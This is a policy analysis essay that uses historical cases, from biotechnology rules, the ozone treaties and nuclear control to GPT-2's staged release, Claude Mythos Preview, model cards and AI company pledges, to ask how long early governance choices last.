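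Lawyers had anticipated this kind of problem. Soon after the 1986 decision, Fogelman pointed out in the journal *Environmental Law* that the plant pest law applied only to organisms that harm plants, and that the main law on toxic chemicals might not cover living organisms. An interagency committee had already concluded that existing statutes did not adequately cover biotechnology research.

The department eventually changed its approach in May 2020, when it issued a rule that exempted certain plants if breeders could have produced them by conventional means and they were unlikely to pose a greater pest risk. A federal court in California struck the rule down in December 2024. The department then went back to its pre-2020 regulations, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Restarting the old permit, notification and petition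 procedures took three months, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* from APHIS, the department's inspection service. In June 2026 APHIS sent a new interim rule to the White House for review, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

Europe had the reverse problem, a category that covered too much, at least in the view of plant breeders and eventually of the European Commission. The EU replaced one of the 1990 directives in 2001 but kept the basic approach, and in July 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with the new editing techniques counted as genetically modified. According to the Commission, governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2026. It will apply from July 2028, and only to plants. The European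 Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) divides edited plants into two groups, the second of which will stay under the existing rules.

This is the best comparison among these cases because two large jurisdictions started differently and then faced the same new technique. By the 2020s both were trying to exempt roughly the same plants, those that conventional breeding could have produced. The early choices affected how long it took to get the exemption, who could block it and which rules came back when a reform failed, but they did not fix what officials wanted. In mid-2026 both jurisdictions were still applying older categories that their own officials had tried to replace. This pattern fits the middle reading of the claim about early governance.

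### The ozone treaties

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties promised to do research, exchange data and cooperate, and they agreed on a procedure for adding protocols later, but the convention did not restrict any chemicals. Some governments had wanted cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. They instead got a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to convene talks on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target date.

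Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol on schedule in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century. Less than three years later, in 1990, the parties replaced that target with a complete phase-out. They could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without waiting for every country to ratify the change. In 2016 they used the same forum to agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. Every member state of the UN has joined both the Vienna and Montreal treaties.

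It is hard to tell how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the later limits on CFCs. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica would have led governments to negotiate anyway, and large producers such as DuPont could sell substitutes. But the mandate and timetable for negotiations were in place before the discovery, so the convention plausibly saved a year or two. It also did not commit governments to a guess about what level of CFC use was safe.

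### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government was seriously considering giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. The consultants wanted ownership because they thought inspections alone would not be enough.

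The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN that June. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States would have given up much. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, which the Americans would not accept. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

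Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 each was negotiating largely for propaganda. If so, this case does not satisfy the first of the four premises, because there may have been no workable alternative to choose. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

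The IAEA began by promoting civilian nuclear power and checking that the materials it helped to supply did not go into weapons. Its work grew after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required member states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. The institution that lasted therefore relied on inspection, the method the 1946 consultants had thought inadequate. The IAEA's later success is one reason people now propose an equivalent for AI.

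Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from this episode. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe used it to argue that a blueprint for international control drafted many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because the outcome in 1946 depended on spies, public opinion, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few men. Dafoe still thought the planning worthwhile, since it leaves people better prepared. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI treaties, stresses how reluctant countries are to give up sovereignty. All three lessons are compatible with the record, and we cannot tell from a single failure which matters most. Zaidi and Dafoe also treat the period as one observation, and recommend learning from how people behaved during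 it rather than from how it ended.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 came out of a later and less ambitious effort. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build missile defences at no more than two sites, and later at only one. The theory was that if either side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles. Stix and Maas credit the treaty to a network of natural and social scientists who agreed on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues.

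Their account ends with the signing of the treaty, which lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and in June 2002 the United States left to build defences against countries such as North Korea. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade, and much of the reasoning that had persuaded officials in the 1960s no longer applied. An AI agreement that lasted as long, from 2020 to 2050, would very likely have covered the period that the early AI governance writers cared about, so the withdrawal counts as a break only over a longer span. The treaty's weakness was that one government could decide alone when to end it.

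### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A disaster can seem to make earlier governance choices irrelevant. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in about ten thousand children, mostly in Europe, before its makers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for more evidence that it was safe. In October 1962, Congress passed a much stricter drug law that required companies to prove a new drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug after a fixed period unless the FDA objected.

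The requirement to prove that a drug works came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. The requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other senators had weakened the bill by June 1962, and the thalidomide story broke in American newspapers in July. Congress then restored and strengthened the bill's safety provisions but left out Kefauver's proposals on patents.

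The new powers also went to an existing agency, the FDA. Companies had been submitting new drugs to it since 1938, under a law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. A disaster can change policy a great deal at once, but Kefauver and the drafters of the 1938 law had already done much to determine the direction of the change in 1962. This gives some support to people who work on AI rules that have no chance of passing yet. It also suggests that they cannot control which parts of their work a legislature will adopt.

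### How far the analogies hold

These cases are famous because something dramatic followed, so the share in which early choices lasted is not evidence of how often early choices last in general. Stix and Maas chose Asilomar and the ABM Treaty to illustrate successful cooperation, and a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 to illustrate the harm from division. These examples help explain their argument but don't test it, because Stix and Maas picked them to fit it.

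In 1992 governments approached climate change as they had approached ozone in Vienna, agreeing on a general convention first and specific commitments later. The climate forum has also lasted more than thirty years, and nearly every country takes part, but global emissions are higher than when it began. A durable forum gives governments somewhere to act, but whether they do depends on the cost, and replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

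Speed is a more serious difference. The EU will have taken ten years to get from the 2018 court ruling to rules that apply. OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models a month before that ruling. Fast change makes an early category fit badly sooner, but it also gives legislators less time to replace the category before the next generation of systems arrives. We might therefore expect early AI rules to stay in force long enough to matter but to be poorly suited to the systems they cover.

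Who owns the technology also matters. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and would probably continue to do so whatever governments did. Governments could still regulate CFCs and medicines, which private companies made, because they controlled access to markets those companies wanted. NIH had leverage over biologists because it funded their research. Frontier AI developers don't depend on research grants, so drug law is a better model for governing them than Asilomar.

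A trained AI model is also much easier to copy than a uranium enrichment plant. Zaidi and Dafoe list lower barriers to entry and harder verification among the differences between AI and nuclear technology. A regulator with the FDA's powers could stop a company from selling a model, but could do little once thousands of people had downloaded it. Techniques for splicing DNA also spread easily, but NIH's rules worked reasonably well because most people using the techniques worked for universities with a lot to lose. The companies that train the largest AI models also have a lot to lose, but many of the people who might run a copy do not.

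### Which choices lasted

The table separates the parts of each case.

| Early choice | Kind of choice | How long it lasted | What changed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar's safety levels for experiments | Detailed rule | 1975 to 1978 | Evidence that the risk was lower |
| Gene-splicing as the trigger for NIH review | Legal category | Since 1976 | NIH proposed a replacement in 2026 |
| Three US agencies sharing biotechnology | Agency jurisdiction | Since 1986 | Still in place |
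| Genetically modified organisms in EU law | Legal category | Since 1990 | A 2026 law narrows it for plants from 2028 |
| Vienna Convention | Negotiating forum | Since 1985 | Still in place |
| Halving CFCs | Numerical target | 1987 to 1990 | A stricter target |
| Atomic Development Authority | Blueprint for a new institution | Never took effect | Soviet and American mistrust |
| Limits on missile defence | Agreement between two rivals | 1972 to 2002 | US withdrawal |
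| FDA review of new drugs | Agency jurisdiction | Since 1938 | Congress strengthened it in 1962 |

Legal categories, agency jurisdictions and negotiating forums lasted longest because other people build on them. Companies design products around a category, agencies hire staff for their jurisdiction, and diplomats bring the next problem to the forum where they already meet. The short-lived choices were mostly estimates of how dangerous something was, expressed as a safety level or a percentage. New evidence could show that an estimate was wrong, and officials could change it without changing the rest of the system. The blueprint for atomic control, by contrast, failed because it required rivals to give up a great deal at the start.

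Nine rows from a handful of well-known cases can't establish a general law, and the durable choices were not always good ones. A forum or an agency can take on new work, as the ozone treaties and the FDA did. A category is more troublesome, because it can stay in force, and courts will keep applying it, after it no longer identifies the dangerous cases. American officials had some sense of this in 1986, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* asked for public comment on the proposed definitions of "pathogen" and of a new organism. It called the definitions critical because they would determine which organisms got certain kinds of review.

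## Research culture: publication habits and trained people

Unlike legal categories and agencies, which laws and budgets hold in place, a research habit lasts only as long as researchers keep it up. It spreads when they copy each other or take it to a new job. Baum's argument that a norm of caring about social effects would carry over to more powerful systems depends on such habits. Three began in 2019 and 2020: holding a model back while people test it, publishing a document about its limits, and adding a statement on social effects to a research paper. Researchers also carry knowledge and contacts from job to job, which may matter even where a habit has died out.

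### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible continuation of a few lines of text. It extended an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news report several paragraphs long, which included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. AI researchers normally shared their trained models, but OpenAI feared that people would use this one for fake news, spam and abuse. It published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the others in May, August and November, an approach it called "staged release".

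*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI paused between releases of GPT-2 so that it and outside partners could research the risks. Partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, the second largest 6.72 and the third largest 6.07. The small gap between the top two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It hoped the staged release would be a useful test case for developers of future powerful models.

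Some OpenAI staff had this longer purpose in mind from the start. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based partly on interviews, quotes a senior employee under the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron expected progress to speed up, and thought researchers had to start changing their publication norms "when it will seem like a big joke" if they were to be ready five years later. This is the argument for early governance, and Cameron was acting on it. OpenAI also had a competitive motive. It wanted to frame the debate before anyone else did, and in January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned long, realistic articles as a possible use of a related model.

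Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. Shevlane explains that a lab would find this suspicion hard to avoid because a powerful new capability brings scientific credit as well as risk. A lab that calls its work dangerous therefore also seems to be calling it a breakthrough.

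Staged release could delay misuse only if nobody else published a similar model first. Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, which many research groups could afford. By late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news articles. They held back the largest version but gave it to researchers who emailed them, and they published the training code. Their lead author thought it more dangerous to keep such models from people who could study defences than to share them. In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it, partly because OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more exciting. Leahy decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff, but two recent Brown University graduates released a model of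 the same size in August.

Shevlane calls the result a partial success. A malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2, and several research groups held back larger models until OpenAI had released its own.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, was less satisfied in hindsight. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) found that every misuse OpenAI had listed happened, but mostly years later, with much better systems and less serious effects than expected. OpenAI had not listed what Clark considered probably the most disruptive use, low-grade text that people churn out to make money online. Clark also suspected that holding GPT-2 back had led people to make more copies of it to prove OpenAI wrong. By Clark's rough estimate, the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024, so no restriction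 could have lasted long.

Some researchers tried to build on the precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still listed staged release as an option, but gave an example of how easily it fails. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and 12 days later someone leaked the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

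Most developers chose other methods. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry came to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online interface and did not release the weights. Leading American companies still sell access to their best models this way. Shevlane treats the interface as a larger break with scientific publishing than staged release, because the developer keeps control over how people use the model. But the interface also lets the developer charge for each use. Companies would probably have adopted it for the money, so the alternatives premise is doubtful here.

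### Did Mythos Preview follow the example of GPT-2?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the general public. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

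*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the announcement used OpenAI's early tactics. The Mythos release had a good deal in common with OpenAI's earlier one, but almost every detail differed.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, spam and abuse | Attacks on software |
| Evidence of danger | Sample texts and a study of generated news | Working exploits for real flaws |
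| What the developer withheld | The larger versions | The whole model |
| Who had early access | Research partners | Organisations that maintain important software |
| What followed | All weights public after nine months | A public model of the same class, with safeguards, after two months |

The best evidence of a direct link is that some of the same people were involved. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Marcus, a critic of the company, takes this as a sign that they were repeating a publicity trick, but it would fit equally well if they had learned caution. Either way, the people running Anthropic knew what had happened with GPT-2.

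There is much less evidence that this knowledge influenced the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's hacking abilities, and its overview of the release decision does not mention GPT-2. It also says the company's own safety policy did not require the restriction. In 2024, Clark publicly concluded that slow release had backfired, which gave little reason to try it again. Clark had also faulted OpenAI for making strong claims without enough experiments, and Anthropic did publish much stronger evidence in 2026. But any company that expected to be accused of hype would have had reason to do that.

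The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview releases might also look alike because both copied computer security researchers. Researchers who find a flaw conventionally tell the software's maintainer and wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws Mythos Preview finds, and giving defenders the model first applies the same reasoning to the model itself. OpenAI borrowed from the same field in 2019 when it called the GPT-2 release an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

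The timing of OpenAI's restrictions also suggests a common cause. In February, two months before Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of special access for defensive security work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's limited release "fear-based marketing", yet OpenAI gave a security version of its GPT-5.4 model to only a few organisations, as Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports. The two rivals disagreed about the motive but adopted similar restrictions once their models became good at hacking, and they would probably have done so even if OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 on the first day.

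The evidence from GPT-2 so far supports only the weak version of the claim about early governance. A memo or email in which Anthropic's staff discussed the 2019 release would strengthen the case, especially if it showed that they chose a restriction they would otherwise have rejected.

Competition limits how long such restrictions last. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that anyone could pay to use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release followed Anthropic's original plan to widen access once it had better safeguards. The company also kept a version with fewer safeguards for approved users, under an arrangement with the US government. Still,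 two months gives the maintainers of the world's software little time to fix the flaws such a model can find. It is also less than half as long as OpenAI delayed GPT-2, by Shevlane's higher estimate.

### From model cards to system cards

In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that every trained model come with a short document giving its intended uses, the data behind it, its known problems, and separate test results for different groups of people. Someone considering a smile detector could then check whether it made more mistakes on older men than on young women.

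This habit can be traced from one document to the next. OpenAI published a model card with GPT-2 and said the card was based on the paper by Mitchell and colleagues. In 2023 OpenAI published a longer "system card" with GPT-4, and a footnote listed model cards as one of its inspirations. The new name reflected the document's wider scope, which included usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Other developers, including Anthropic, took up the term.

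Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. It covers hacking, biological weapons, whether the model deceives its users, and whether the model might have interests of its own. The concerns of 2019 are less prominent. Anthropic put its tests for political and social bias in an appendix because it considered them less important for a model with so few users. It describes the training data in a few paragraphs, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text from other models. That description doesn't give enough detail to check for the kinds of gaps that worried Mitchell and colleagues.

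Developers were still expected to publish a safety document alongside a new model. This practice was easy to keep because each company could extend the format to cover new dangers without anyone's permission, much as NIH added new techniques to its guidelines on recombinant DNA. The documents also bear directly on governance, because outsiders learn from them what a company tested and found. By 2026, laws in California and the European Union required some disclosure of this kind.

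Competition has repeatedly weakened the practice of documenting new models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or computing power, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had also withheld material when it first announced GPT-2, but it published a paper explaining how it had built the model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

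Critics could complain about these omissions because a norm already existed. Without model cards, companies would probably still have published some safety results, if only to reassure business customers, but outsiders would have found it harder to say what was missing. Model cards are therefore a better candidate than staged release for an example of the middle reading, that early choices make good governance easier later. The case is still incomplete because there is no major AI industry that developed without model cards to compare against.

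### NeurIPS impact statements

The third habit, discussing the harm that research might do, began with a rule. In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers expect this of authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, adopted a version of the idea in 2020 and required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Authors who thought the question did not apply to their work could say so. Researchers at Oxford, including Dafoe and Shevlane, published a guide to writing the statements.

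Shevlane argues that NeurIPS regulated papers because they were easy to regulate. Each paper already had to go through peer review at a fixed time of year, with its authors' names on it. If the conference had started by asking which research outputs were most dangerous, it might have looked at trained models or code instead.

The same publishing system weakened the statements. Many authors objected that their work was too theoretical to have identifiable effects. Others said that harm came from whole fields of research, so hundreds of papers would carry much the same statement. Shevlane thinks both objections had merit. A new capability usually comes from thousands of small contributions, so it is hard to hold any one eight-page paper responsible.

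Two studies examined the content of the 2020 statements. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample and sorted it by theme, such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and by how specific and certain the authors were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all roughly 1,900 accepted papers and compared them by country, subject and type of employer. They looked at how far authors engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded mainly that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what makes a good statement.

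Both studies measured what researchers wrote in their statements. Neither could show whether writing a statement led a researcher to drop a project or change how they released a model. That would require comparing similar researchers who did and did not have to write one. The conference required statements from everyone in the same year, so that comparison was impossible within it.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021, before anyone could have learned much from it, and replaced it with a checklist. The checklist asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, but answering "no" was not by itself grounds for rejection. By 2024 ICML, another leading conference, also required impact statements, but its instructions included a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing in particular to mention.

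The practice has therefore survived in a weaker form, but the relevance premise fails because the practice does little to govern frontier AI. Companies do not need a conference's approval to release a model, and they increasingly keep their most important methods secret. Even a strict rule at NeurIPS would not have covered GPT-4 or Mythos Preview, neither of which went through peer review before release.

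### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Publication habits are only part of what research leaves behind. In his 2020 essay comparing AI with the early control of nuclear weapons, Dafoe set out a simple model of how governance research might affect the world, working backwards from the end.

Research helps if it has already provided something that leads a person to make an important decision better, whether that person is a company's chief executive, a general, a diplomat, an activist or an AI researcher. Dafoe calls such things assets. They include technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, and advisers who know the subject and have the reputation and contacts that make people listen to them.

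Dafoe contrasts two views of what makes research valuable. On the "product" view, the value comes mainly from the written answer, as with research that yields a usable vaccine. On the "field-building" view, it comes mostly from the people the work trains and the connections they make. Suppose a student writes a paper in 2019 on how countries might verify an AI treaty. Later chips make its proposed method useless, and hardly anyone reads it. But while writing it, the student learns how inspections work and meets several officials, one of whom asks for advice when treaty talks begin in 2027. The paper was a failure on the product view but may have been very worthwhile on the field-building view.

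Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. For technical research on AI safety, Dafoe thought the product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value. The essay gives no calculation for either figure. Dafoe directed a centre that trained governance researchers at the time, so the estimate favoured the centre's own kind of work. It is best read as an experienced person's judgement about priorities.

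Under this model, researchers still have reason to take care over their papers, because people gain expertise and credibility by trying to answer real questions well. Dafoe compares this to government funding of basic science, where committees award grants for the quality of the research although much of the public benefit comes from training scientists. He also expected the written product to matter more as a problem became urgent and well defined, as when someone has to draft the constitution of an important new institution.

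This view of research also explains why Dafoe valued planning for international control even though he predicted that early blueprints would fail. H. G. Wells, for example, imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see some of their political consequences before the bombs existed.

The three publication habits fit this prediction fairly well. Releasing versions of a model from smallest to largest was a detailed procedure for the systems of 2019, and developers soon gave it up. Model cards lasted, but they were more a template than a plan, since later authors could replace nearly all of the contents. However, Dafoe's prediction concerned international agreements, which require the consent of rival governments. A conference or company can adopt a procedure on its own, so early plans may do better there than the essay's example suggests.

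### Where the people went

Many people who worked on AI governance between 2018 and 2020 later appear in or near positions of authority, as we would expect if Dafoe was right about assets.

| Person | Work around 2018 to 2020 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Directed the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford | Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Led research and partnerships at the same centre | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute |
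| Toby Shevlane | Studied the GPT-2 release as a doctoral student in Oxford | Google DeepMind |
| Charlotte Stix | Coordinated the European Commission's expert group | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception |
| Jack Clark | Directed policy at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Irene Solaiman | Led OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models |
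| Ben Buchanan | Studied AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University | White House adviser on AI until January 2025 |

Solaiman also wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, so one person took the ideas about staged release from OpenAI to a company with a very different attitude to openness.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper from May 2023, is one example of how such a network operates. It argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and manipulation, and let the results influence decisions about training and release. Shevlane was the lead author, and the others included Dafoe, Leung, Clark, Garfinkel and Whittlestone, who by then worked for three competing AI companies, a research centre and a think tank. Several of them had known each other's work for years, and they wrote the paper after GPT-4 had come out, when they could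 see what needed testing. This is roughly what Dafoe hoped for in 2020, that researchers would build competence early and write the plan later.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview followed the same pattern. Tests revealed a dangerous ability, and the company restricted the model. But Anthropic might have done so without the paper, because the danger of a model that can break into every major operating system is obvious even without a theory of evaluation.

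A more basic problem with using the careers in the table as evidence is that these people are easy to find because they succeeded. A fair test would track everyone who worked in the relevant groups in 2019, including those who left for unrelated jobs. Even if a high proportion had succeeded, we still wouldn't know who would have filled the posts otherwise. Governments and companies began hiring AI policy experts in large numbers around 2023. Without the early groups, they might have hired equally good people from cybersecurity or arms control, or people who needed two years to learn the subject.

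A researcher could better judge whether a fellowship helps people reach influential posts by choosing one with many applicants and comparing those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been similar at the start, so if the winners were far more likely to hold influential posts five years later, the fellowship probably helped them. If the others reached similar posts by another route, the training made less difference than it seemed to.

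Holding a post also doesn't show that someone changed a decision. Buchanan worked on the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Some of the agencies' work under the order may have outlasted it, but we can't learn how much from a list of job titles. We would need drafts, minutes and the recollections of people who disagreed with the adviser.

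People can also change their minds between the early work and the later decision. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI recommended that governments track AI systems' abilities and their effects on society. Clark still believed this in 2024 and had argued for it in testimony to Congress and at international summits. But by then Clark had come to oppose several ideas popular among people worried about advanced AI, including licences for developers and new government bureaucracies, partly because the GPT-2 predictions had been wrong about timing.

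## Company pledges and corporate structure

A company can put a promise in writing so that it still applies after its leaders leave or change their minds. Two of the best-known promises about AI date from 2018. Google said it would not build AI for weapons, and OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AI better than humans at most valuable work. Both companies are still leading developers, so these promises would apply directly to frontier AI if they had lasted.

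### Google and Project Maven

Google made its promise after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI that analysed drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its AI Principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

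Most of the principles were broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The firmest part was a list of four areas in which Google wrote that "we will not design or deploy AI", including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is arguably not a weapon in this sense, so Google might have been able to continue Maven under its own rules. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

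Nobody outside Google could enforce the list. The company decided what counted as a weapon and could change the list whenever it liked. The pledge still affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications.

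On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google also said democracies should lead in developing AI.

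The first reason explains little. Progress in AI can make a technical rule obsolete, but a ban on building weapons applies as easily to a 2025 model as to a 2018 one, so the pledge was still relevant when Google dropped it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google made the change weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing doesn't show that the government asked for it. Google's rivals had also begun to supply the US military by then, so the pledge was costing Google more business than it had in 2018.

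### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

OpenAI's promises had more legal backing. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit in 2015. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests first. It feared that developers would race to build advanced AI without taking time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shared its values and took safety seriously if that project came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance of success within two years. The Charter left OpenAI to judge both the odds and the other project's values.

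In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns (at 100 times their investment for the first investors), and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In a 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that the cap reduced its incentive to pursue unlimited profit and to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

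The nonprofit's board could enforce these commitments by dismissing the chief executive. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also enforce them, because they supervise charities.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not pursue the mission with hardly any staff. The episode was not a clean test of the Charter, because the board did not accuse Altman of breaking it.

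The attorneys general had more success. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from both states, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with profit. The nonprofit stayed in control, and the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments.

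Under these commitments, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires disputes to go to a San Francisco court and prevents either side from ending the agreement alone.

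OpenAI removed its profit cap. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead holds shares that were worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Taylor (2025) in *Built to benefit everyone*. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) puts the stake at 26 per cent and notes that the foundation could sell it and still control the board through a special class of share.

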